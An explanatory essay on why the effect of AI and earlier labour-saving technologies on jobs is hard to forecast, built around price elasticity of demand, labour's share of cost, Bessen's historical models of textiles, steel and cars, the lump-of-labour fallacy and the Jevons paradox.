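# Why the effect of a new technology on jobs is hard to predict

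## What a forecast of jobs has to predict

Labour-saving technology reduces the work needed to make something. A power loom let one weaver make the cloth of several, and a spreadsheet lets one clerk do sums that once took an office full of people. People have feared for centuries that such machines would leave too little work to go round, which John Maynard Keynes called "technological unemployment" in 1930. Mass unemployment of this kind has not happened so far. Susskind (2025), in *The Economics of Work and Technology*, explains that new machines displace people from some tasks but raise the demand for people at the tasks that remain. The balance between these effects has varied widely, so some trades have almost vanished while others grew for decades as their machinery improved. Artificial intelligence (AI) has again raised the question of which trades will shrink and which will grow.

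Any answer has to start from a piece of arithmetic. The number of people in an occupation equals the output they produce multiplied by the labour that each unit of output takes:

employment = output × labour per unit of output

If a town buys 10,000 loaves a day and every 1,000 loaves take two bakers, the town has 20 bakers. A better oven that lets each baker make 5 per cent more bread leaves that number unchanged if the town also buys 5 per cent more. The number of bakers equals the number of loaves sold divided by the number each baker makes. This is true by definition, so it can't produce a forecast by itself. A forecaster has to predict both how much bread each baker will make and how much the town will buy.

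Many forecasts about AI deal only with the second factor. Forecasters estimate which tasks a machine can do and how much labour that would save, then count the saving as lost jobs. This assumes, usually without stating it, that output stays fixed. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* describes the same jump from what a technology can do to what happens in the labour market. Its best-known example is Geoffrey Hinton's advice, ten years ago, that people should stop training radiologists.

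A forecast of jobs has to predict demand as well as output per worker. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, estimates that output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century. Someone in 1800 who foresaw this rise but assumed that consumption would stay the same would have expected about 29 of every 30 jobs to disappear. But consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed about three times as many workers as before (100 ÷ 30), leaving aside imports and working hours.

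Researchers also know much more about which jobs AI could affect than about future demand. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) judged that economists are probably better than most people think at measuring which jobs AI could affect, but that they do not know which jobs will see growing demand.

### Tasks, productivity, elasticity and exposure

An occupation is a set of tasks that employers pay one kind of worker to do. Tax preparer is an occupation, for example, and its tasks include typing in figures from a client's receipts, asking for missing papers, choosing deductions and signing the return.

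Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. A preparer who finishes four returns in an eight-hour day produces half a return an hour. The inverse, two hours of labour per return, is the second factor in the equation.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Economists call demand elastic when this number is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1. Hardly anyone buys more table salt when it gets cheaper, so demand for salt is inelastic. When air fares fall, many people take trips they would otherwise have skipped, so demand for air travel is more elastic.

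Exposure is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a technology could do or speed up. Tax preparers have a good deal of exposure to AI through data entry, and plumbers have little. In the best-known estimate, from 2023, Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock counted a task as exposed if access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would cut the time it takes by at least half. They found that around 80 per cent of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and roughly 19 per cent at least half. The economist Imas complains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that people take "80 per cent exposed" to mean that 80 per cent of the job will disappear, although Eloundou and colleagues made clear that they did not mean this. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) distinguishes AI that can do all of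 a worker's tasks, which may replace the worker, from AI that can do some of them, which may let the worker concentrate on the rest.

An exposure score need not predict hiring, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) tested three standard scores on firms' job advertisements after the release of Claude Code 2.0, an AI programming agent. None of the three significantly predicted which firms' advertisements would grow or shrink, though a separate measure of exposure to AI agents did. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) reports that in the British civil service, occupations with higher average exposure had fewer vacancies from the second year after ChatGPT's release onwards. That study covered 949 occupations, and the result held under every check the researchers ran. The findings may differ because the studies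 cover different periods and use different methods. Another possible reason is that a ministry does not sell its work, so lower costs bring it no additional customers and its output may stay roughly fixed.

### From what a machine can do to how many people work

Several steps lie between a new capability and a change in employment, and a forecast can go wrong at any of them. Suppose that a country has 1,000 tax preparers, that typing in figures takes 40 per cent of their hours, and that a new program can halve that time. Each return then takes 20 per cent less labour. A forecast based on this step alone would predict 200 lost jobs.

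The capability estimate may be wrong, because a program that does well on test documents can do badly with crumpled receipts, and a program that fails this year may succeed next year. Forecasts of capability are often quite specific. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) quotes a study projecting that AI could reach success rates of 80 to 95 per cent on most of the tasks examined by 2029, at a minimally sufficient quality. Such a number is useful, but a jobs forecast still has to work through all the later steps.

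Next, firms have to adopt the program. Say that firms handling half of all returns do so within the forecast period, so that the average saving across the trade is 10 per cent. Forecasters easily misjudge how quickly a technology spreads from first use to ordinary use (its diffusion), because installing software and reorganising work around it cost money. Imas adds that a firm's gain from automating a task depends on what else the worker does. Suppose automating the task costs $10 million. If it is the last task in the job that still needs a person, the firm saves the whole wage. If 19 others remain, the firm still needs the worker, and the investment is much harder to justify.

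Cutting labour by a given percentage lowers total cost by a smaller percentage, because the cost also includes rent, insurance and other expenses. If preparers' wages make up half the cost of a tax return, using 10 per cent less labour lowers the cost by 5 per cent, before counting what the firm pays for the program.

Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that buyers receive as a lower price. If pass-through is four fifths, a saving worth 5 per cent of the price lowers the price by 4 per cent. Where few firms compete, the owners may keep the saving as profit, and a forecast of cheaper returns and more customers would then be wrong.

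At an elasticity of 1.5, a 4 per cent price cut brings in 6 per cent more returns. Forecasters can overestimate demand if they assume today's elasticity will hold at a much lower price, because demand can reach satiation, the point at which further price cuts bring in little extra business. They can also underestimate demand, because, as Bessen notes, technology may improve quality, customisation or speed of delivery, all of which can raise demand without any change in price.

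The tasks left to people matter too. The 10 per cent saving holds only if those tasks take as long as before, and they may not. Someone has to check the program's entries, and preparers may spend the time they gain on longer conversations with clients. Or the software may go on to take over everything else, in which case, as Bessen points out, more demand creates no work for people. Such complete automation has been rare. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation.

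Employment in the occupation can now be calculated by multiplying the number of returns by the labour each one takes. Returns are up 6 per cent and labour per return is down 10 per cent, and 1.06 × 0.90 is 0.954, so 954 of the original 1,000 preparers remain. With an elasticity of 0.5 there would be 918, and with an elasticity of 3 there would be 1,008. The program and its capability are the same in all three cases. The forecast can still be wrong if something unrelated, such as a simpler tax code or a recession, also changes employment.

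The last step is to go from jobs in one occupation to jobs in the whole economy. Households that pay less for their tax returns spend the difference on other things, and former preparers look for other work. A forecaster who adds up the losses in each occupation and treats the total as unemployment leaves out both effects. The new work is also the hardest part to predict. According to Bessen, predictions of technological unemployment have consistently failed to anticipate major new sources of demand.

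Elasticity matters beyond this example's invented figures. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can take on either people or AI workers. AI ends up doing about a third of the work whatever the elasticity, but unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity is 1.5, by 0.7 points when it is 4 and by 0.3 points when it is 8. Real labour markets may behave differently, but in the simulation, a forecaster who knew only the share of work that AI would do could not have told these cases apart. An elasticity of 1.5 already counts as elastic, yet jobs are still lost, as they are among the tax preparers.

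### Whose jobs, and at what wage

The figure of 954 preparers concerns one occupation. Public debate about "jobs lost to AI" confuses employment in an occupation with employment in an industry, employment in the whole economy, and what happens to the people who do the work now. Küsters and Schneider, who study the history of the idea of technological unemployment, propose that economists include a time span and a scale in its definition, which would remove some of the confusion.

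An occupation can shrink while the industry around it grows. Accountancy firms employ advisers, receptionists and programmers as well as tax preparers, and cheaper tax returns may bring in clients who then pay for advice. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the official American employment projections, calculates industry and occupational employment in separate steps. BLS's *Employment Projections* explains that the agency first works out employment in each industry from that industry's output, then divides it among occupations using a table of the occupations each industry employs.

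Total employment can hold steady while some groups do badly. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the American labour market was broadly stable in the three years after ChatGPT's release, with no pattern of rising AI exposure among the unemployed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* reports disruption among early-career workers in exposed occupations, none among older workers or in less exposed occupations, and small changes in total employment. Both can be true because young workers are a small part of the workforce, so a severe loss among them barely changes the total.

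Part of the reason may be that firms can shrink without dismissing anyone. In the simulation's low-elasticity case, reduced hiring accounts for 13.0 of the 21.6 jobs lost, and layoffs for 8.6. Would-be recruits find no openings, though people who already have jobs may hardly notice. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* suggests another reason, which is that younger workers tend to do a narrower range of tasks, so the same exposure score can mean a worse outcome for them than for an experienced colleague.

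A healthy total number of jobs does little to help someone who loses theirs if the new vacancies are in another city or call for other skills. In *A World Without Work*, Susskind (2026) calls this frictional technological unemployment, in which there is enough work but people cannot take it up because of mismatches of skill, place or identity. In structural technological unemployment, there is not enough work for people to do. Retraining might help with frictional unemployment and would do much less for structural unemployment.

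Wages are a fifth outcome, and they can move in the opposite direction from headcount. When software takes over routine tasks, a worker can spend more time on the remaining tasks and do them better, which makes that worker more valuable to the firm. Imas points out that this can raise pay in an occupation even as it loses jobs because customers do not buy enough more to keep everyone busy. Forecasts that AI will raise accountants' wages and that it will cut accounting jobs can therefore both be correct.

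### The lump of labour and its mirror image

The lump-of-labour fallacy is what economists call the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to be done. Susskind (2017), in *3 myths about the future of work (and why they're not true)*, traces the name to 1892, when the British economist David Schloss wrote about a dockyard worker who made washers on a machine. The man, now paid by the piece, was making about twice as many washers a day as before and felt guilty because he thought he was "taking away the work of another man". He overlooked that if washers become cheaper to make, their price falls, people buy more of them, and somebody has to make those too. St. Louis Fed's *Examining the “Lump of Labor” Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020) gives the general principle that demand for labour derives from demand for the things that labour makes.

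The fallacy amounts to holding output fixed in the employment equation. This is generally wrong, but it can be nearly right for a single product. Imas imagines a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten a day and people want no more calculators than before, the firm keeps one worker and dismisses nine. So a forecaster who has found that demand is inelastic can predict job losses in one occupation without committing the fallacy.

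The opposite mistake is to assume that new demand always makes up the loss. Fortune (2026) reports an essay in which David George, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed the idea of an AI job apocalypse as a "complete fantasy" that rests on an old logical error, the lump-of-labour fallacy. But exposing that fallacy shows only that the amount of work can grow, not that it will grow enough or that people will be the ones to do it. Susskind calls this mistake the "lump of labor fallacy fallacy" and sums it up by saying that "demand for tasks isn't demand for human labor". His example is satellite navigation, which makes human drivers better at their work today but will later make driverless cars more efficient, so that more journeys would mean more work for the cars rather than for human drivers.

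Tawil, in an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reduces the AI jobs debate to two questions: when AI will complete many work tasks reliably, and how many new jobs will appear and how quickly. Evidence on the first does not settle the second, and people who disagree in public are often answering different questions.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also assumes, openly and for a practical reason, that demand makes up for lost jobs. Its projections begin with the size of the labour force and the growth of the whole economy, then work through final demand and industry output to industries and occupations, with some going back and forth. This is nearly the reverse of forecasting from what a machine can do. BLS also assumes full employment. It explains that if AI raised productivity growth equally in every industry, its method would show higher output and exactly the same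 number of jobs. The method could handle gains that differ between industries, but the agency has no data on what those would be. BLS describes its projections as what would happen under stated assumptions, not as a forecast. Because full employment is one of those assumptions, the projected total can't show that AI won't cause mass unemployment.

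## When cheaper production adds jobs and when it removes them

In the example of the 1,000 tax preparers, the number of jobs rose or fell depending on the assumed price elasticity of demand. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, calculated the elasticity at which job losses turn into gains, then estimated the elasticity for three American industries over a century or more. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, applied the same model to artificial intelligence.

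### When wages are the only cost

Picture a cloth industry that pays for nothing except labour. Each hour of work yields A yards of cloth, so A is labour productivity, and L hours of work yield A × L yards. The mills compete, so a mill that charged more than its costs would lose its customers to a rival. An hour of work costs the wage w and produces A yards, which makes the price of a yard

p = w/A

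If weavers earn $20 an hour and weave 10 yards in that time, cloth sells for $2 a yard. At a price p, buyers want a certain number of yards, D(p). The mills weave that many, and dividing by the yards woven per hour gives the hours of work:

L = D(p)/A

A better loom raises A, which changes L in two ways. Each yard takes less work, which removes hours. Cloth also gets cheaper and people buy more of it, which adds hours. Suppose that A rises by 1 per cent. The price falls by 1 per cent and, if ε stands for the elasticity, buyers take ε per cent more cloth. Each yard takes 1 per cent less labour. Together the two effects give

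percentage change in employment = ε − 1

If the price elasticity of demand is 2, a 1 per cent improvement in a loom's productivity raises employment by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.5, employment falls by 0.5 per cent, and if it is 1, employment does not change.

The cut-off is 1 because, when wages are the only cost, all the money that customers spend on cloth goes to weavers. At a given wage, the number of weavers can rise only if customers spend more on cloth in total. A price cut raises total spending only when the elasticity of demand is above 1.

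If the elasticity of demand, ε, stays constant, doubling productivity multiplies employment by 2 to the power of (ε − 1). Employment doubles if the elasticity is 2 and falls by about 29% if it is 0.5.

Faster technical progress makes employment change faster, but the elasticity of demand determines whether it rises or falls. Bessen points out that productivity in American textiles and steel grew at similar rates in the nineteenth century, when employment was rising, and in the late twentieth, when it was falling. So a forecaster who knows only that a technology is improving quickly cannot tell whether to expect hiring or layoffs.

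### When labour is only part of the cost

A real mill also pays for raw cotton, power, machines and rent. Let s be the labour share of cost, and suppose that each yard needs a fixed amount of everything else, at unchanged prices. A 1 per cent rise in productivity lowers the labour cost of a yard by about 1 per cent, but it lowers the whole cost by only s per cent. Buyers then take ε × s per cent more cloth, so

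percentage change in employment = (ε × s) − 1

Employment grows only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1/s, where s is the share of wages in the cost of production. If wages are half of the cost, the elasticity has to exceed 2. If they are a fifth, it has to exceed 5, which is true of few products.

Incomplete pass-through raises the required elasticity further. If sellers pass on a fraction t of the saving, the price falls by t × s per cent and the elasticity has to exceed 1/(s × t). For the tax preparers, whose wages made up half the cost of a return and whose firms passed on four fifths of the saving, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. The trade therefore lost 46 jobs with an elasticity of 1.5 and gained only eight with an elasticity of 3. A profit margin raises the cut-off only if sellers let the margin widen when costs fall. A shop that always adds 20 per cent to its costs still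 cuts its prices in proportion.

Suppose now that productivity doubles and the elasticity is 2, with price, output and employment all starting at 1.

| Labour share of cost | Pass-through | New price | New output | New employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 0.50 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | four fifths | 0.60 | 2.78 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | all | 0.75 | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | four fifths | 0.80 | 1.56 | 0.78 |

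If a technology halves the labour needed for each unit and demand has a constant price elasticity of 2, the effect on employment depends on labour's share of costs. When labour is the whole cost, the price halves, output quadruples and employment doubles. When labour is half the cost, the price falls by only a quarter, because the other costs don't change. Output then rises by 78%, which is too little to offset the halving of labour per unit, so employment falls by 11%.

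Employment falls to 0.89 of its original level even though the elasticity of 2 equals the cut-off for a labour share of one half. It holds steady for the first small improvement, but as labour gets more productive, it becomes a smaller part of the cost and the cut-off rises. By the time productivity has doubled, labour costs 0.25 out of a price of 0.75, or one third, and the cut-off is 3. To keep every job through the whole doubling, demand would need a constant elasticity of about 2.4. A forecaster who applies today's labour share to a large change will therefore overstate employment.

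The cut-off for ε is lower if mills can use more labour in place of other inputs, for example by running a night shift instead of buying more looms. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of labour to other inputs rises when labour becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to them. Employment then grows when (s × ε) + (1 − s) × σ is above 1. With a labour share of one half and a σ of 0.5, the cut-off for ε falls from 2 to 1.5.

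The plain version, p = w/A, fits the historical record better than one would expect, given that factories also bought raw cotton, ore and coal. Bessen compared labour productivity with the ratio of wages to prices. The correlation was 0.98 in cotton textiles and 0.88 in steel. For steel up to 1974, before energy and materials became much more expensive, it was also 0.98. Other costs per unit were probably falling too. If a new process saves labour, fuel and materials in the same proportion, the price falls by that proportion and the cut-off goes back to 1. The 1/s version fits a technology that saves only labour.

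### Why demand becomes less elastic as the price falls

The condition is hard to use because a product's elasticity changes over time. Bessen explains this change using an idea from Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who wrote about the price of stone in 1844. When stone gets cheaper, the people who already build with it save money. Others begin to use it in place of brick or wood, or to pave roads. People buy stone for a particular use only when it costs less than that use is worth to them.

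In the early nineteenth century, Bessen writes, the average adult had one set of clothing, and families made much of their cloth at home, which was very slow work. Cheap factory cloth filled a large unmet demand. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full closets and already used cloth for curtains and furniture. Prices kept falling, but because demand was largely satiated, each cut sold much less additional cloth.

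A made-up example shows how satiation affects jobs. Suppose a bolt of cloth has 100 possible uses, worth $1, $2, $3 and so on up to $100, and the only cost is labor at $10 an hour.

| Price of a bolt | Bolts sold | Hours of work per bolt | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| $50 | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| $10 | 90 | 1 | 90 |

A 10 per cent price cut from $90 to $81 raises sales from 10 bolts to 19, but a 10 per cent cut from $10 to $9 raises them only from 90 to 91. As the price falls, total hours of work rise until it reaches $50 and then decline, although sales keep growing. Bessen calls this pattern an inverted U.

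If F(p) is the share of all uses that are worth less than the price p, demand is 1 − F(p), measured as a fraction of the most that people would ever buy. Bessen proves that if values follow a common distribution such as the normal, lognormal, exponential or uniform, demand is elastic above some price and inelastic below it. An industry that starts above that price and keeps improving will first gain jobs and later lose them. The proof does not cover the Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very valuable uses. Elasticity is the same all along that tail, and employment can keep rising as long as the price stays within it.

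In the model's simplest form, people compare the value of a use with the working time needed to pay for it, so doubling everyone's pay has the same effect on demand as halving the price. The model also assumes that nothing else gets cheaper fast enough to replace the product.

### Cotton, steel and cars

Bessen fitted this model to American records of cotton cloth, raw steel and motor vehicles. He measured output in yards, tons and vehicles, without adjusting for quality for most of the period. Consumption per head is output plus net imports, divided by the population. Labour productivity is output divided by production workers' hours. The fitted curve has three adjustable numbers: the ceiling that consumption per head approaches, the typical value of a use, and how widely the values spread.

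| | Cotton cloth | Steel | Cars and trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years fitted | 1820–1995 | 1860–1982 | 1910–2007 |
| Growth in output per hour, per year | 2.9% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Elasticity at the start | 2.13 (1810) | 3.49 (1860) | 6.77 (1910) |
| Elasticity at the end | 0.02 (1995) | 0.16 (1982) | 0.15 (2007) |
| Share of variation in consumption that the curve accounts for | 99.3% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

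Output per hour that grows at 2.9 per cent a year rises about 150-fold in 175 years, so a yard of cloth in 1995 took less than a hundredth of the work it took in 1820. In steel, output per hour rose about eighteenfold. Yet all three industries spent more decades gaining workers than losing them. Bessen (2019) concludes in *Automation and Jobs* that automation first created jobs because demand was highly elastic, then destroyed them once demand was satiated.

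Bessen puts the peak of employment in the car industry nearly a century after the peak in textiles. American mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth had about 350,000 production workers in 1950 and 16,000 in 2011. Over the same years, the number in the steel industry fell from about 550,000 to 100,000.

The timing depends partly on how much buyers differ in the value they place on a product. Car buyers differed less than cloth buyers, so a fall in price brought in many of them at once. Bessen uses this to explain why employment grew faster in cars than in textiles even though productivity grew more slowly. In the fitted curves, consumption per head was about a quarter of its eventual ceiling for cotton, about half for steel and about 70 per cent for vehicles when each market's elasticity dropped to 1.

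Employment can keep rising for decades after demand per head becomes inelastic, if the population grows or the working week gets shorter. Bessen calculates employment by multiplying consumption per head by population, correcting for imports, and dividing by what one worker makes in a year. A shorter week reduces what each worker makes, so the same output takes more workers. According to the fitted curve, the elasticity of demand for steel fell below 1 between the two world wars, but the mills still had 550,000 production workers in 1950.

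### How strong the evidence is

The model's employment figures follow the real ones closely over long periods, but they miss the Great Depression and the extra workers in vehicle plants during the Second World War. They also miss the collapse in textiles after 1995 and in steel after 1982. Bessen fits the model only up to those years because the consumption figures do not count the cloth and steel in imported clothes and machinery. Moving the cut-off years slightly made little difference.

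The close fit is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the curve was fitted to the same years it "predicts" and the employment figures use actual population, working hours and productivity. Consumption per head rose and then levelled off, a pattern that many smooth curves with three adjustable numbers would fit well. A quadratic curve, with no theory of uses behind it, accounts for about 98 per cent of the variation for cotton and steel and 90 per cent for vehicles.

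Bessen also checked whether booms in demand might be changing productivity, which would bias the estimates. He reran the predictions with the calendar year in place of productivity. The new predictions correlated with the original ones at 0.97 for cotton textiles, 0.99 for steel and 0.75 for vehicles. Bessen finds this somewhat reassuring about bias. But the high correlations for textiles and steel also mean that nearly any variable that grew steadily for a century would have fitted those industries about as well as productivity did.

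Even so, the main finding is visible in the raw figures without any model. Output per hour kept rising at a fairly steady rate while growth in consumption per head slowed almost to a stop. The exact elasticities are less secure, and Bessen calls them "very rough".

### Imports, rising incomes and services

Imports are the most familiar other explanation for the lost factory jobs. To measure their role, Bessen used the model to estimate how many jobs would have been lost without them. Textile mills lost 334,000 production jobs between 1950 and 2011, and the model accounts for 238,000 of these, or 71 per cent. For steel, it accounts for 361,000 of the 450,000 jobs lost, or 80 per cent. Trade, the recession and changes in taste account for the rest.

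How much the model explains depends heavily on the period. Of the 104,000 textile jobs that disappeared after 1995, it explains only 36,000, or 35 per cent. Most of the others disappeared because American clothing factories, which had bought the cloth, could not compete with foreign ones. Imports of cloth itself were still small, at about 9 per cent of domestic production in 2005. A 1995 forecast of textile jobs based only on productivity and consumer demand would have missed the larger cause of the losses. The long-run percentages are also less exact than they look, because for the years after 1995 (and after 1982 for steel) they come from extending the fitted curve beyond its data.

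Another explanation is rising income. Engel's law, named after the nineteenth-century statistician Ernst Engel, holds that people spend a smaller share of their income on necessities as they get richer. This could explain why textile jobs declined, but it cannot easily explain why they first grew, because cloth would have to have been a luxury in the nineteenth century and a necessity in the twentieth. Matsuyama addressed this problem in 2002 with a model in which people satisfy their wants one after another as their income rises. Bessen objects that consumption rose sharply after particular inventions: the power loom in American mills in 1814, the Bessemer steel process in 1856 and Ford's assembly line in 1913.

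Bessen's other argument against income is weaker. American income per head rose thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold and, by Bessen's account, inflation-adjusted prices fell about a thousandfold. Bessen concludes that prices often mattered far more than incomes. But Bessen's model sets the price equal to the wage divided by productivity. If wages rose about as much as income per head, an 800-fold gain in productivity would make cloth only about 27 times cheaper after inflation. A thousandfold fall makes sense only for the price of cloth relative to wages, which already includes the rise in income. On this arithmetic, cheaper cloth and higher pay contributed about equally to making cloth more affordable.

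The regressions also leave unclear whether income and price affect demand differently. Bessen added a term that allows for a difference and found that it was not statistically significant, but for cotton the margin of error was so wide that even quite large differences would have been insignificant. The estimated elasticities therefore measure how demand responded to cheaper cloth and rising pay together. They are less reliable for predicting what happens when one industry cuts its price and incomes stay the same, which is the case a forecaster usually has to judge.

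The third account of industrial decline is a shift towards services, and its best-known version comes from William Baumol in 1967. Factories raise productivity faster than services do, so in some conditions their share of all workers falls. The nineteenth century doesn't fit this theory either. Factories gained workers while the farms' share fell, even though output per hour grew faster in textiles and steel (about 3 per cent a year) than in corn, oats and wheat (2.3 to 2.6 per cent). A theory based only on differences in productivity growth would have predicted the opposite. Services may have grown partly because of satiation, as households with full closets spend their money on something else.

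### Could anyone have known the elasticity in advance?

Bessen could see the whole curve, but someone in 1830 could see only the steep part, which is compatible with a market that fills up at 20 yards a head or at 130. From the proof about common distributions, this person could have concluded that demand for cloth would probably become inelastic one day, but not when. The pattern was easy to miss even in hindsight. Bessen notes in *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run* that earlier historians, including Robert Zevin in 1971, had seen demand become less elastic during the Industrial Revolution but attributed this to the special conditions of the time.

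Whether cheaper production will add or remove jobs can be easier to guess than how many. In 1810, for example, most adults owned one set of clothes and would have liked another, which a visitor could have seen without statistics. Bessen suggests looking for this kind of large unmet need among people with varied uses for the product. For industries that already use a technology, Bessen expects the elasticity of demand to change little over ten or twenty years. Demand for new products is harder to predict because nobody can observe it before the products exist.

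However, elasticity falls as the price falls, and time has no effect of its own. In the steel industry, elasticity fell from 3.49 to 1 over about a sixfold gain in output per hour, which took steelmakers some sixty to eighty years. An industry that made the same gain in five years could see the same fall in elasticity in five years. Bessen accepts that faster technical change creates jobs faster while demand is elastic, but also ends that phase sooner. An elasticity measured before a very large price cut may be of little use afterwards.

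Bessen ran a test using only information a forecaster could have had. After two centuries of falling prices, demand for factory goods should be closer to being satisfied than demand for most services, so computers should hurt employment more in manufacturing than elsewhere. He took American surveys from 1984 to 2003 that asked people whether they used a computer at work, and compared the answers with the growth in hours worked in 227 industries up to 2007. Average levels of computer use were associated with employment growing about 1 per cent a year faster outside manufacturing and shrinking by about 3 per cent a year within it.

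The result is weaker under stricter methods. When Bessen allowed each industry its own growth rate, computer use was associated with job losses in both groups, and the losses were much larger in manufacturing. Growth may also lead industries to buy more computers, so Bessen predicted computer use from how much of an industry's work people did sitting down in the 1970s, before most offices had computers. The difference between the two groups then had the expected sign but was no longer statistically significant. The rule of thumb ranked the two groups correctly each time, but it didn't reliably predict whether employment in services would rise or fall.

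Richmond (2026) made more recent estimates for a much finer set of jobs, covering more than 900 occupations, in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The report used the GPT-5.4 model to estimate how much more of each occupation's output people would buy within two to three years of a 10 per cent price cut. Estimated demand was among the least elastic for the work of firefighters and home health aides, and among the most elastic for that of graphic designers and software developers.

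Richmond calls the figures rough indicators, and there is little to check them against. The report describes them as largely consistent with published estimates, but for teachers the model gave 0.3 to 0.45, while a study of Wisconsin found 0.72. Both estimates are below 1, so the predicted direction of the effect on jobs is the same, but an error of that size could reverse the prediction for occupations with figures close to 1.

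The highest elasticity estimates in the report are about 1.8. If wages were the only cost, an elasticity that high would mean more jobs. When other costs are in fixed proportion to output, it adds jobs only if the occupation's pay is more than about 56 per cent of the cost of the product, even if the whole saving is passed on to buyers. A software developer's pay may be that large a part of the cost of a custom program. A graphic designer's pay is a small part of the cost of a packet of cereal, so a cheaper box design would hardly change the price of the cereal or the number of packets sold. But the cereal company, which buys the design, may order more designs when they are cheaper, so a forecaster has to decide whose demand to measure before looking up an elasticity.

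Better records of prices and quantities as they change would help replace such guesses. The Argument reports that Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more economic data in real time.

### When the product needs no human labour

Every version of the condition so far assumes that people still make the product and technology only makes them faster. If a technology does the whole job, labour per unit is zero, so employment is zero at any level of output. The price no longer includes wages and depends on what the machines cost to buy and run. Even if demand is so elastic that the lower price increases sales a hundredfold, the extra output creates no work for the people who used to make the product.

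Employment can get close to zero well before that point. In the industry where labour was half of the cost and the elasticity was 2, a tenfold rise in labour productivity cuts the price to 0.55 of its starting level, raises output to 3.3 times its starting level and cuts employment to a third. Further gains can keep shrinking the labour in each unit towards zero, but the other costs keep the price above 0.50, so output can never be more than four times its starting level.

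Bessen limits the model's use for AI to the next ten or twenty years for two reasons. Later on, AI may be able to replace people completely in many more occupations, and markets that are elastic today may have become saturated. When Bessen wrote this in 2019, AI still failed badly at many of the tasks people do, and he expected most applications to automate only part of an occupation. For example, the number of paralegals increased as software that searches documents for lawsuits spread. Richmond raises a similar possibility for the longer run, that AI could make some kinds of output so cheap and abundant that no realistic growth in demand could keep up, but leaves open how quickly this might happen.

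*Old Man Jevons Can't Save You Now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the model's first step, which treats a new machine as something that makes workers more productive. It argues that this was reasonable when very few goods could be made without people, but is no longer reasonable when a machine can make the product by itself.

In an intermediate case, AI can do the same jobs as people and firms choose between them. *Displacement Is Endogenous* simulates this case, and people in the simulation lose jobs even at an elasticity of 1.5 because firms with little room to grow replace existing employees with AI. At an elasticity of 4 or 8, firms expand to about 350 positions or more, and most of the AI workers fill new positions. High elasticity helps workers in the simulation because expanding firms keep hiring people as well as AI. If AI were cheaper and better in every position, firms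 would have no reason to hire people for the new ones, and whatever work remained for people would be in other tasks, such as installing and repairing the machines or deciding what they should make.

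## The Jevons paradox, and whether it applies to labour

People who expect AI to create jobs often appeal to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total use of it. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that better engines and furnaces would lead Britain to burn more coal. People who apply the same reasoning to workers' time predict that when AI lets a lawyer finish a contract in fewer hours, clients will buy more hours of lawyers' work in total.

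### What Jevons argued about coal

Jevons worried that Britain would use up its cheap coal and lose its industrial lead to countries such as the United States. Many people replied that engineers would learn to get more work out of each ton. Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect economical use to lower consumption, and wrote that "the very contrary is the truth".

Jevons starts from a multiplication much like the employment equation, in which the coal an industry burns equals the number of factories times the average amount each one burns. If ironmasters learn to smelt with less coal, their profits rise and attract investment in new furnaces. The added output lowers the price of pig iron, people buy more of it, and the new furnaces eventually burn more coal than the improvement saves. Jevons conceded that this might not happen within every trade, but thought that growth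 in one trade would stimulate others that also burned coal.

Jevons's main example was the steam engine. Engineers rated an engine by the weight of water it could raise one foot with a bushel of coal. The average engine of 1769 raised 5.6 million pounds, James Watt's engine of 1776 raised 21.6 million, and the average Cornish engine of 1830 raised 43 million. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that it cost too much to run. In Jevons's words, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Each later saving made steam cheap enough for another use, much as Dupuit had described for stone. Engines drained mines, then drove factories, and Jevons expected steam ploughs and more steamships to follow.

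Jevons's clearest figures came from the Scottish iron industry. Ironmasters began to blow heated air into their furnaces, which cut the coal needed for a ton of pig iron from seven tons to between two and two and a half. Output rose from 37,500 tons in 1830 to 1,160,000 tons in 1863. The furnaces' coal consumption rose from 262,500 tons, at seven tons per ton of iron, to 2,320,000 tons, at two. Jevons called this a tenfold increase, though it was about 8.8-fold.

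This comparison is too generous to the hot blast because it credits it with all the growth of the trade. Scottish output had already nearly doubled between 1820 and 1830. If it had kept growing at that pace with furnaces that still burned seven tons of coal per ton of iron, they would have used about 2.1 million tons of coal in 1863, only a little less than they did use. That projection is crude, since buyers might not have wanted so much iron at the old price. But the paradox holds only if coal use was higher than it would have been without the improvement, and a rise over time does not establish that. According to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014), Keynes wrote in 1936 that Jevons's argument about coal was "over-strained and exaggerated".

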